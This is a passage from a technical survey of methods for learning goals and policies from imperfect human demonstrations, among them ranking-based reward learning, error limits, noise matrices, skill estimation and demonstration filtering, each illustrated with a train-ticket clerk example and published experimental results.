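Noise makes mistakes more common only if $q$ is greater than $1/|A|$, the rate at which random choice finds the best action. The clerk who wants to save time books the best ticket 60% of the time, well above one in three. The clerk who wants to save money books the best ticket only 10% of the time, so noise reduces that clerk's mistakes.

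| Bookings made at random | Direct | One change | Late-night | Average worth if saving time | Average worth if saving money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Half | 47% | 32% | 22% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| All | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 | 1 |

D-REX ranks the top row first whatever the goal. If the designer caps the sum of the squared ticket values, the best fit to this ranking gives each ticket a value proportional to its share of the clerk's bookings minus one-third. Direct trains get the highest value and bargains the lowest, as in a simple count. SSRR would probably fail the same way, because its rough reward comes from the same bookings and would also score the clerk's usual mix above random booking.

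A demonstrator who is good overall can still pass on a bad habit. The driver who keeps 115 cm from the kerb while aiming for 100 cm has such a habit. Adding random steering makes the driving worse, so ranking the noisier driving lower is correct. But it also makes the 115 cm distance rarer, so the learned reward may give a higher value to the habit as well as the skill.

The experiments don't test this. The demonstrators for D-REX were partly trained agents, and Chen and colleagues measured their curves on policies trained to be optimal. Human rankings can correct a habit because they add outside information about the goal, whereas D-REX adds only the assumption that the demonstrator beats random behaviour.

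### Limits on how far short people fall

An observer could put a limit on how bad each demonstrator is instead of ranking them. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) studied this for one optimal expert and some weaker ones in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*. Their example is a racing team with professional drivers, test drivers and trainees. If the team knows that a trainee is nearly as good as a professional but drives differently, the difference can't matter much, which rules out many reward functions.

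Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert. Let $d$ be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends on each action in each state, so that $r \cdot d$ is its average reward. Its shortfall, or regret, under the reward function $r$ is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r, d) = \max_{d'} r \cdot d' - r \cdot d,$$

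where the maximum runs over everything a policy could achieve. If demonstrator $k$ behaves according to $d_k$ and falls at most $\epsilon_k$ short, the feasible reward set is

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r : \mathrm{SubOpt}(r, d_k) \le \epsilon_k \text{ for every } k \,\}.$$

Each demonstrator contributes one constraint, and only the rewards that satisfy all of them remain. This requires no assumption about how often people make each kind of mistake.

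The best possible average is 2 per ticket under either goal, so the clerk's usual mix falls 0.5 short if the goal is time and 1.5 short if it is money.

| Declared limit | Goals that remain |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Neither |
| 1 | Time |
| 1.5 | Time and money |

(Kim and colleagues rescale every reward function so that its values add up to 1. The ticket values add up to 3, so on their scale a limit of 1 becomes 1/3.)

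Suppose the limit is 1.5, which leaves both goals possible. Suppose also that a second clerk with the same goal books two direct trains, three journeys with one change and five bargains. This clerk falls 1.3 short if the goal is time and 0.7 short if it is money, so a limit of 1 for the second clerk would rule out time, but a limit of 1.4 would still leave both goals possible.

In general, a new demonstrator narrows the set exactly when some reward still in it gives them a shortfall larger than their limit. Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. Suppose earlier demonstrators used $n$ different state-action pairs between them, and the new demonstrator spends a share $\alpha$ of the time on other pairs. A reward of $1/n$ for each of the $n$ pairs and zero for all others gives the earlier demonstrators no shortfall, so it must still be in the set. The new demonstrator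 falls $\alpha/n$ short under this reward, so a limit below $\alpha/n$ removes it.

### Recovering the right rewards

Kim and colleagues want to recover the rewards under which the truly best policy is optimal. They measure the remaining error as this policy's largest shortfall under any reward left in the set. They prove two guarantees, both of which require that the declared limits have not excluded any of the rewards they want to recover.

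The first guarantee applies when some weighted mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy. The error is at most the distance between the mixture and that policy, plus the mixture's average limit.

The other requires enough variety among demonstrators that every seriously wrong reward would put at least one of them over their limit, but none of them has to be close to optimal. For each wrong reward, some demonstrator must already be close to their limit under a correct reward, and must fall further short of the best policy under the wrong one. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough, but their limits have to be nearly exact, which is hard to achieve when their goal is uncertain.

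Even a successful recovery leaves useless rewards in the set. For example, a reward that values every action equally satisfies any limit on error, because no demonstrator can fall short under it. To choose among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues pick the one that gives the average demonstrator the largest advantage over a baseline policy that the designer believes is much worse, such as random behaviour.

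This choice can bring back the problem with D-REX. With a limit of 1.5, both of the clerk's possible goals remain. The clerk beats random booking by 0.5 if the goal is time and trails it by 0.5 if the goal is money, so the rule picks "time" even if the clerk wanted to save money.

### Where pooled estimates stay wrong

Boltzmann and ranking methods typically fit one reward function to all the evidence at once, so a large amount of poor evidence can outweigh a little good evidence. Kim and colleagues prove that this error can persist when their own set is almost exactly right.

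Suppose action A is right and action B is wrong. One good demonstrator picks A 90% of the time, and three poor ones always pick B. If a Boltzmann model uses $\beta = 1$ for everyone, its best fit makes B better than A by the widest margin the scale allows, because B accounts for 77.5% of all choices. Suppose instead that we limit the good demonstrator's error to 0.1 and the poor ones' to 1, which permits anything. If B were better by $\Delta$, the good demonstrator would fall $0.9\Delta$ short, so $\Delta$ can be at most 0.11. Adding more poor demonstrators does not weaken that constraint.

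Giving the poor demonstrators a lower $\beta$ helps only up to a point, because enough of them will still outweigh the good one. But the proof requires every $\beta$ to be positive. A designer who knew that the poor demonstrators' choices might be worthless could set their $\beta$ to zero, and then no number of them would outweigh the good one.

The ranking example has three actions, of which A is the best. One demonstrator always picks A, two pick B 98% of the time and A otherwise, and one always picks C. The ranking places the first three demonstrators above the one who picks C, but doesn't order those three. Two of the three comparisons favour B, and the rewards must add up to 1, so the ranking method gives the whole reward to B. Kim and colleagues' method correctly chooses A because it is given an error limit of zero for the demonstrator who always picks A, which amounts to labelling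 A as optimal. If the ranking also placed this demonstrator above the two who prefer B, the ranking method would choose A as well. The example shows that an incomplete ranking can lead to the wrong choice, but the two methods don't start with the same information.

### Tests with partial knowledge

In their first experiment, Kim and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that each move a traveller from one square to another. Each simulated demonstrator knew about some of the portals and took the best route that didn't use the others. The researchers set every limit to 0.1 and compared their method with a Boltzmann-type (maximum-entropy) method with $\beta = 1$. The table shows how far short the truly best policy fell under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps, so lower is better.

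| Demonstrators | Kim and colleagues | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One, who knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Twenty, who each know a different portal | 0.043 | 0.550 |
| Twenty, who know from one portal up to all twenty | 0.002 | 0.330 |

The middle row is the most informative because none of those demonstrators was close to optimal. Not knowing about a portal is a systematic error, but each portal was known to at least one demonstrator. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if they had all missed the same one.

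The language-model experiment comes closer to a case of shared error. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They measured how often the model scored a correct answer above a copy with one wrong tool name. With maximum entropy, it did so 32% of the time on average, below the 50% expected by chance. With the new method, the figure rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five.

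The result is encouraging because most of the demonstrators made the same mistake on any given call. But the baseline policy in this experiment wrote "unknown" for every call. By asking for a reward that favours the demonstrators over that baseline, the researchers had in effect told the system which mistake to avoid.

### Who could know the limit

The clerk's shortfall depends on the goal, so a manager who declares a limit of 1 is also claiming that the goal is not to save money. The limit adds information only if the manager has a separate reason to believe it, such as reports from travellers that their tickets were never far from what they wanted. A racing team can compare lap times, although a team that cares only about lap times already knows the goal.

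A trial week with a known goal helps less here than it did in measuring the clerk's habit. If the clerk books the usual mix in a week when the manager asks for fast journeys, the shortfall is 0.5. Applying that figure to ordinary weeks would rule out "money" even if the clerk books the same mix whatever the goal. To be safe, the manager would have to test both goals and use the larger shortfall, 1.5, which rules out neither goal.

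Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring how well the system performs on validation data. But measuring performance requires other evidence about the goal, such as ratings from the people the system serves.

The observer learns less than they could have if the limit is too high, and may rule out the truth if it is too low. A limit of 0.4 excludes both of the clerk's goals, so the observer can at least tell that something is wrong. With a limit of 1, the observer gets no such warning if the clerk wants to save money. The observer becomes certain of the wrong goal, and new demonstrators can't correct this because they can only remove rewards from the set. Treating the limit as fallible evidence would be safer. If the two goals start out equally likely and the manager's claims of this kind are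 right nine times in ten under either goal, "money" should keep a probability of 10%. The version for language models is less strict, since it penalises violations instead of forbidding them.

A comparison may be easier to get than a limit, and Kim and colleagues show how to add comparisons as further constraints. Knowing only that the second clerk did better than the first is enough for the manager to rule out "time", under which the second clerk averages 0.7 and the first 1.5. When nobody can supply either a comparison or a limit, a system can try to estimate each demonstrator's skill from the unlabelled recordings, as *Imitating the Imperfect* does.

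## Treating demonstrated actions as noisy labels

People who train image classifiers often collect labels from search engines or non-experts, and some of those labels are wrong. Some demonstrated actions are wrong too. The situation corresponds to the image, the action that best serves the demonstrator's goal is the true label, and the action the demonstrator took is the recorded label. Methods for noisy labels estimate the true labels from many unreliable ones. They don't need a reward function, but they do need an assumption about which mistakes people make.

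### The noise matrix

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, write this assumption as a table $T$, the noise matrix. Its entries are

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{recorded label is } j \mid \text{true label is } i),$$

so each row adds up to 1. A demonstrator who never errs has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose that one type of ticket is right for all ten of the clerk's trips, and that the clerk books each of the two wrong types 20% of the time. The matrix then has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.2 everywhere else. The clerk booked six direct trains, three journeys with one change and one late-night bargain. These bookings favour "direct is right" over "one change is right" by

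$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.2}\right)^{6-3} = 27 \text{ to } 1,$$

and over "the bargain is right" by $3^{6-1} = 243$ to 1. If the three types started out equally likely, direct trains now have a probability of 96%.

Now add the clerk's habit of taking the direct train at the top of the page on 60% of bookings, and let the first matrix govern the other 40%. The errors now lean towards direct trains:

| Right ticket | Books direct | Books one change | Books late-night |
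|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| One change | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Late-night bargain | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Under this matrix, the same ten bookings favour direct over the bargain by only 1.2 to 1, and they favour one change over direct by 7.6 to 1. The six direct tickets are roughly what the clerk would book anyway, and three of the other four are journeys with one change. (A journey with one change is never the best ticket under either of the clerk's two possible goals. An observer who is sure of those goals is left with odds of 1.2 to 1 for "time".)

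The bookings don't provide enough evidence to choose between the two matrices. Their best explanation under the leaning matrix is only about 1.5 times as probable as their best explanation under the even one. Each row of a noise matrix describes the behaviour the observer expects from a person with one intent, so choosing a matrix means choosing a model of behaviour. Boltzmann rationality also gives a matrix, with one row of choice probabilities for each goal.

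### Correcting the loss

Behavioural cloning on noisy labels produces a model that predicts the recorded action, errors included. Patrini and colleagues give two ways to make it predict the right action instead. Forward correction lets the model output its probabilities $\hat p$ for the right action, passes them through the noise matrix, and compares the result with the record. If the recorded action is $j$, the loss is

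$$-\log \sum_i T_{ij}\, \hat p(i \mid s).$$

Backward correction uses the inverse matrix $T^{-1}$ to adjust the loss. For the even matrix, the inverse has 2 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. When the record shows a direct ticket, the corrected loss is twice the loss for "direct" minus half the loss for each of the other two types. If "direct" is the correct label, the average weight on its loss is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The average weight on the loss for each other type is $0.2 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0$. On average, the corrected loss is therefore the same as if every label were correct.

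Both corrections require the right matrix, and it must have an inverse. The inverse of the leaning matrix contains weights as large as 5.75, so a few unusual bookings can change the result a lot. If the clerk took the top train every time, all three rows would be identical, so the matrix would have no inverse and no correction could recover the right ticket. In experiments on images and film reviews, forward correction worked better than backward correction.

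A designer can estimate the matrix by checking some of the records by hand. Patrini and colleagues also prove that "perfect examples", inputs whose true label is certain, are enough to estimate it. If a direct train was the only way to reach certain urgent meetings on time, the clerk's bookings for those meetings give the first row. This works even when the clerk usually books the wrong option. If the late-night bargain is certainly right for some trips, and the clerk books it for 24% of them and a direct train for 68%, those bookings give the third row.

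The method assumes that the probability of each error depends only on the right action, not on the situation. A clerk who scrolls on quiet afternoons but not on busy mornings breaks that assumption. Patrini and colleagues describe the assumption as an approximation, and found that estimating the matrix of error probabilities was the main obstacle to near-perfect results.

### Losses that need no matrix

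Some losses work without a noise matrix if the errors are spread evenly. One simple example is $1 - \hat p(\text{recorded action})$. Added up over the three ticket types, it always comes to 2, whatever the model predicts. If $\ell$ is the loss on the right ticket, the average loss under the even matrix is therefore

$$0.6\,\ell + 0.2\,(2 - \ell) = 0.4 + 0.4\,\ell.$$

Minimizing this also minimizes $\ell$, and doing so doesn't require knowing the 20% figure. The right type only has to be more likely than each wrong one. *Skeptical Deep Learning with Distribution Correction* (2018) credits Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson with proving in 2015 that the related "unhinged" loss has this property for two classes.

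On the clerk's bookings, this loss is lowest when the model always predicts a direct train. Minimizing it therefore amounts to taking a majority vote, and is just as vulnerable to errors that mostly go in the same direction.

Another approach, which *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls label refurbishment, replaces each recorded label with a blend of that label and the model's own prediction. This helps when the model has already learned the right pattern from the rest of the data. If the model has learned the clerk's habit instead, blending changes some correct bargain labels to direct trains.

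### Weighting by confidence

Someone who watches basketball can often recognise a good pass without being able to make one. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, use such judgements to decide how much each recorded action should count. They assume that a share $\alpha$ of the data comes from a good policy and the rest from worse ones. A confidence score $r(x)$ is the probability that a particular state-action pair $x$ came from the good policy. By Bayes' rule, the good policy's own distribution is

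$$p_{\text{good}}(x) = \frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\, p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the distribution of all the data. Giving each pair a weight of $r(x)/\alpha$ therefore makes the mixed data resemble the good part.

People would tire of scoring every movement, so the method, called 2IWIL, asks for only a few scores:

1. Collect scores for a small part of the data.
2. Train a classifier on them and use it to predict the missing scores.
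3. Imitate the demonstrations with the weights $r(x)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the average score.

In the second step, a pair with a score of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a good example and 0.3 of a bad one. If $\ell_+$ is the classifier's penalty when the pair is good and $\ell_-$ its penalty when the pair is bad, the total is

$$r\,\ell_+ + (1-r)\,\ell_- = r\,(\ell_+ - \ell_-) + \ell_-.$$

The last term doesn't contain $r$, so unscored pairs can help to estimate it.

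Wu and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and swimming robots. One-third of the data came from a fully trained policy and two-thirds from two half-trained ones. A classifier replaced the human judges and scored 20% of the pairs. 2IWIL earned far more reward than a method that imitated everything equally, and more than one that used only the scored pairs. On one of the robots, adding random errors to the scores did little harm to performance.

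The experiment did not include judges who share a bias. Suppose a reviewer knows the clerk should be saving money, and gives each direct ticket a score of 0.05, each journey with one change 0.2 and the late-night bargain 0.9. The weighted totals are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, so the ticket the clerk booked once makes up half of the weighted data. A reviewer who thinks good clerks book fast trains would push the weights the other way. Like human rankings, the scores help only if they add correct information about the goal.

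Some later methods estimate confidence from the demonstrations alone, without human scores. According to *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023), these estimates tend to drift when most of the data is poor, and end up highest for the poor behaviour.

### Estimating who is skilled

Records often show who gave each demonstration, even if nobody has judged its quality. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use the names to estimate the right policy and everyone's skill together. Their method, ILEED, gives person $i$ a skill $\rho_i(s)$ between 0 and 1 in each state $s$, since someone may be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming. The person then acts according to

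$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\, \pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{|A|},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the right policy and $|A|$ the number of actions. In effect, each person has a noise matrix with evenly spread errors, and the size of the errors depends on the person and the situation. The system adjusts the policy and the skills until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. With every skill fixed at 1, this is ordinary behavioural cloning.

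More than one combination of skill and right policy can fit the same actions. The clerk's 60/30/10 mix could come from a clerk with a skill of 1 whose right policy is 60/30/10, or from a clerk with a skill of 0.7 whose right policy books direct trains 71% of the time and journeys with one change 29%. Beliaev and colleagues prove that only one right policy fits if the system knows which skills each state calls for, and if the states overlap enough in those skills that a wrong estimate in one would cause a visible misfit in others. The proof also requires people's errors to be of the assumed kind.

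ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings across robot control, grid worlds and chess endgames. The average gain in reward was 7% and the largest was 60%.

Assuming that errors are evenly spread can make consistency look like skill. The second clerk from the discussion of error limits has the same goal as the first, but booked two direct trains, three journeys with one change and five bargains. ILEED fits a single right policy to both clerks. Its best fit to these twenty bookings is that the first clerk is skilled and the second books at random, because the first clerk's bookings are more concentrated on one kind of journey. If both are meant to save money, the second clerk is actually the more skilled, and the first is reliably following a bad habit.

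Cheng Pan, Nan Lu and colleagues drop the assumption of random errors in *Imitating the Imperfect*. Their method, LEOS-IL, assumes that everyone switches between the same two policies, one good and one bad:

$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\, \rho^{*}(s,a) + (1 - \alpha_i)\, \rho^{\text{sub}}(s,a).$$

Here $\rho_i(s,a)$ is the share of person $i$'s data made up of action $a$ in state $s$, $\rho^*$ and $\rho^{\text{sub}}$ are the shares that the good and bad policies would produce, and $\alpha_i$ is the person's skill. The bad policy can have any pattern.

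The method learns a score $f(s,a)$, the probability that an action came from the good policy, by predicting whose action it was. If Ann is good 90% of the time and Ben 10%, and they contribute equally, a good action is nine times as likely to be Ann's. So an action that looks like Ann's is probably good. Nobody knows the skills at the start, so the system alternates:

1. Give each person a random skill between 0.1 and 0.9.
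2. Train $f$ so that, combined with the current skills, it predicts who performed each action.
3. Set each person's skill to the share of their actions with a score above 0.5, and return to step 2.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, start again from new random skills if everyone's estimate is nearly the same.
5. Ask an expert whether a few of the resulting labels are right. If most are wrong, swap "good" and "bad" throughout.

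Step 5 is necessary because the records fit equally well with the labels reversed. The two clerks' bookings, for example, fit a "fast" policy of 70% direct trains and 30% journeys with one change, and a "cheap" policy of 70% bargains and 30% journeys with one change. The first clerk follows the fast policy 86% of the time and the second 29%. No number of bookings can show which policy is the good one, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's pair of minus signs left behaviour unchanged. An expert can show which it is by confirming that one bargain was the right ticket. Pan and colleagues used five questions in their main tests and found that one worked about as well.

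The system then trains a policy in a simulator, with $-\log(1 - f)$ as the reward, and keeps retraining the score as it does so. In the harder of two tests, six artificial demonstrators on simulated robots acted well 5% to 15% of the time and otherwise followed a half-trained policy. The table gives the average reward.

| Robot | Behavioural cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL | Imitating only the good data |
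|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,754 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 34 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 437 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

These results are impressive given that 90% of the data came from a bad policy, which was structured and did better than random action. The comparison with behavioural cloning and ILEED isn't quite even, because neither lets the policy practise, but a standard imitation method that did practise scored only 1,440 on Ant.

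The data matched the model exactly, since all six demonstrators mixed the same two policies. Pan and colleagues also set the method's target share of good data to the true value. On Ant, raising the target from the correct 10% to 20% cut the reward from 5,932 to 1,757. Someone with real recordings would have to guess the share, and it would be safer to guess low.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

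Skill estimates come from comparing people, so a mistake they all make equally often is hard to detect. If both clerks booked in the 60/30/10 mix, each ticket would be equally likely to come from either of them, and LEOS-IL would have nothing to learn from. ILEED would infer that both have some skill and that direct trains are usually right.

LEOS-IL can sometimes work even when people share a mistake, but it needs some of them to avoid the mistake more often than others. Suppose both clerks take the top train on half of their bookings and otherwise book as before. The first now books direct trains 80% of the time and the second 60%, but five-sixths of the bargains still come from the second clerk. LEOS-IL can therefore separate a policy of mostly direct trains from one of mostly bargains, and the expert can say which is right.

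This approach also needs examples of the right action. If every driver in the data sits 15 cm too far from the kerb, no recording shows the correct distance, and neither weights nor labels can supply it. A noise matrix can represent this error only if someone measures it some other way and enters it.

### Filtering robot demonstrations

Robotics teams usually do something simpler than any of this. They score each demonstration for quality and discard the worst. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, tested whether this helps, using recordings from robomimic, a public collection in which people steer a simulated robot arm. For each task they had 300 demonstrations from six operators of differing skill, all of them successful. They mainly trained Diffusion Policy, a form of behavioural cloning that generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. On a task called Square,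 in which the arm fits a square nut onto a rod, they found:

| Demonstrations kept | Chosen by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | No filter | 79.7% |
| 225 | Lowest movement energy | 82.4% |
| 225 | Chance | 76.3% |
| 150 | Least jerky movement | 77.6% |
| 150 | Shortest duration | 76.5% |
| 150 | Chance | 70.7% |
| 75 | Shortest duration | 63.0% |
| 75 | Most varied paths | 41.7% |
| 75 | Chance | 62.5% |

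Some filters picked better data than random selection did, but no filtered set was significantly better than using all the demonstrations. A benefit is still possible, since the 95% interval for the best filter in the table runs from a loss of 0.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.4. The filter for varied paths made results worse. Of the 75 demonstrations it kept, 51 came from the least skilled operators and two from the most skilled.

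A score may also measure something other than what its designers had in mind. One published score adds up the power of a movement at every frequency, which sounds like a test for shakiness. Xu and colleagues show that it equals

$$T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t \rVert^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the position of the robot's hand at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. Shuffling the positions into a random order would leave this unchanged, so it cannot detect shaking. On Square it ranked the demonstrations almost exactly by duration.

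The measured benefit of filtering also depends on how the policies are tested. Xu and colleagues first reported each policy's best result from several points in training, with 50 attempts at each point. By that measure, keeping the shortest 75% of the demonstrations raised the success rate from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested only the final policies, with 200 attempts and a common set of starting positions, the same filter lowered it from 80.5% to 79.5%. Picking the best of several noisy results favors lucky ones, but the two tests differed in several ways, and Xu and colleagues can't say how much each contributed to the change.

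### What a weaker demonstration is worth

These results make more sense if weaker demonstrations still contain a lot of useful information. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared two experienced and two inexperienced operators from the same collection, measuring how many demonstrations from each pair it took to reach the same success rate. On the Square task, it took 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the inexperienced operators as from the experienced ones.

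Most of that gap came from slowness. The test counted an attempt as a failure after 25 seconds, and policies trained on the inexperienced operators' data often needed longer to finish. With a limit of 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. On a second task, moving a can between bins, the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so the weaker demonstrations for that task had other faults too.

Slowness makes a demonstration bad only if the demonstrator's goal includes speed. Anyone who filters a dataset by keeping the shortest recordings is assuming that it does.

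Demonstrations were less useful on average when the two groups' data were mixed. If mixing had no effect, a set with equal numbers from both groups would have to be 1.22 times as large as one from experienced operators alone to match its success rate. It had to be 13% larger than that predicted size. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, the mixed set had a lower success rate than the inexperienced operators' data alone, at 47% against 52%. Guo and colleagues say this is consistent with other researchers' explanation that operators who move at different speeds give the policy conflicting examples for the same situation. Still, adding the weaker demonstrations to an existing set of better ones raised success in every case they tried, so a team that already has the weaker recordings should probably keep them.

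The study covers four people and two simulated tasks. Every demonstration in the collection succeeded, so neither the study nor *CuraEval* tests demonstrators who pursue the wrong goal.

### Random faults and repeated ones

Bedi (2026) tested that more directly in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* by damaging demonstrations on purpose. In a simple simulator, a scripted robot picks up an object and carries it to a target. Bedi spoiled 40% of the demonstrations, either with disturbances such as shaking or cutting the recording short, or by making the robot open its gripper halfway and drop the object. Bedi then used seven quality scores to choose which demonstrations to keep, and trained every policy on 150 of them.

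| Training data | Success with scattered disturbances | Success with the repeated drop |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| Filtered for outliers in the actions | 71.3% | 35.3% |
| Filtered for smoothness | 70.0% | 27.3% |
| Clean demonstrations only | 72.0% | 62.7% |

Filtering for outliers removed almost all the damage from the disturbances but none from the repeated drop. The best filter for the drop compared each demonstration, including where the arm and object went, with its nearest neighbours. It raised success to 48.0%, recovering less than half of the loss. Another filter that also looked at positions was fairly good at spotting the faulty demonstrations, but the resulting policy succeeded only 37.3% of the time. A filter that spots faults can still produce a poor policy if it also discards good demonstrations that the policy needs.

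Bedi attributes the difference to averaging, which removes the shaking but not a wrong action that recurs at the same point of the task. The audit used three training runs per condition, and some results for the scattered disturbances varied by 20 points between runs. Bedi also chose a repeated fault that leaves little trace in the actions, so the failure of filters that use only actions partly reflects that choice. The size of the loss that remained even with the best filter is more informative, especially as 60% of the demonstrations were clean.

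### Where weighting has helped

The best results for weighting come from methods that score parts of a demonstration instead of the whole. *WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) does this for a real two-armed robot that folds T-shirts. It trains a model on videos of successful demonstrations, played faster, slower or backwards, to predict how far each clip moves through the task. The model gives low scores to pauses and negative scores to setbacks such as dropping the shirt. The system discards the low-scoring moments and weights the rest by their progress.

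| Longest demonstration allowed | Successes with plain copying | Successes with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 90 seconds | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 120 seconds | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In shirt folding, unlike on Square, adding slower demonstrations ruined the policy trained by plain copying. Folding a crumpled shirt takes far longer than fitting a nut, so a policy that has learned to pause has more chances to get stuck. In a simulated task of putting bottles in a bin, the gain was smaller, from 237 to 290 bottles an hour. The progress score comes from the demonstrations' own timing, so it can detect hesitation and fumbling, but it would also rate an operator highly for quickly and confidently folding the shirt the wrong way.

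*Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also scores individual movements. A movement gets a high score if it heads roughly straight for the target. The tolerance worked best between 20° and 60°. This scoring raised the success rate of the baseline method by 40.3% on average. Penalising low-scoring movements worked better than ignoring them, because the robot also learned what to avoid. But the rule requires a known target and a task where moving straight towards it is right, so it assumes much of the intent that other methods try to infer.

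Other methods use the majority of the data as the standard. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, split long tasks into steps, such as opening a drawer and picking up a mug, and discard the steps that look least like the rest. This keeps the good parts of a demonstration that contains one mistake. Policies trained on the filtered data performed better. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, treat the more typical half of the records as clean, train a model on it, and use the model to repair the other half. They report gains on every task, even when the errors they added were biased in one direction, but they corrupted only a small share of the data.

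Both methods require good behaviour to be usual, which Sojib and colleagues state as an assumption. If the clerk wants to save money, the methods would discard the late-night bargain first, even though it is the best of the ten tickets.

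## Treating demonstrations as known positives

The clerk books only one train per trip, so most good tickets go unbooked, and not being booked is only weak evidence that a ticket is bad.

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on examples known to be good, called positives, and on unlabelled examples that could be good or bad. Applied to demonstrations, it assumes that demonstrated actions are acceptable and that the quality of any other action is unknown. In a noise matrix, this means acceptable actions may be missing from the demonstrations, but unacceptable ones never appear in them.

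Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, faced this problem with a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. The database lists proteins that belong in it, but nobody keeps a list of those that don't. A biologist asked for such a list could only offer all other proteins, which include the missing members Elkan and Noto wanted to find.

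### From "booked" to "acceptable"

Suppose the booking site has offered the clerk 1,000 tickets. Of these, 300 were acceptable, and the clerk booked 100 of the 300. Let $y = 1$ mean that a ticket is acceptable and $s = 1$ that the clerk booked it, and let $x$ stand for what the observer knows about the ticket, such as its price. If the clerk books only acceptable tickets, then

$$P(s=1 \mid x) = P(y=1 \mid x)\; P(s=1 \mid y=1, x).$$

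Elkan and Noto assume that the last factor is the same number, $c$, for every acceptable ticket. In other words, the booked tickets are a random sample of the acceptable ones, an assumption they call "selected completely at random". Dividing by $c$ gives

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{P(s=1 \mid x)}{c}.$$

An ordinary classifier can learn $P(s=1 \mid x)$, because it only has to tell booked tickets from the rest. Here $c$ is 100/300. If the classifier gives a ticket a score of 0.2 for "booked", dividing by $c$ gives the probability that the ticket is acceptable, $0.2 \div \frac{1}{3} = 0.6$. A system that accepts tickets above 0.5 would wrongly reject this ticket if it used the raw score. Even if the observer learns that the clerk didn't book the ticket, the probability falls only to 0.5, since the clerk passes over two-thirds of acceptable tickets.

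Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so a system that only has to pick the most promising ticket can skip the correction. The correction matters when the system has to decide whether a ticket is good enough.

The observer usually won't know that 300 tickets were acceptable. Elkan and Noto estimate $c$ by averaging the classifier's raw scores over positives held out of training. They tried this on 500 good and 1,000 bad points, with a fifth of the good ones labeled. Using 20 held-out positives, they got an estimate of 0.193. The method is exact only if the features leave no doubt that each positive is good. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017).

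### Good tickets further down the page

Now suppose that 100 of the 300 acceptable tickets came first on their page, and that the clerk booked 80% of those but only 10% of the other 200. That still makes 100 bookings, so $c$ still averages one-third. For simplicity, assume the features make it obvious which tickets are acceptable, so the right answer for all 300 is 1.

| Acceptable tickets | Number | Raw score | Raw score divided by 1/3 |
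|---|---|---|---|
| First on the page | 100 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Further down | 200 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the system rejects 200 good tickets because of where the site listed them. The result is even worse if the observer estimates $c$ from the booked tickets. Their average raw score is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.66$, so the tickets further down get only 0.15, and the observer concludes that about 150 tickets were acceptable instead of 300.

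A probability of 2.4 is impossible, so the observer can at least tell that something is wrong. Elkan and Noto point out that no raw score can exceed $c$ if their assumption holds. Capping probabilities at 1 would hide the problem.

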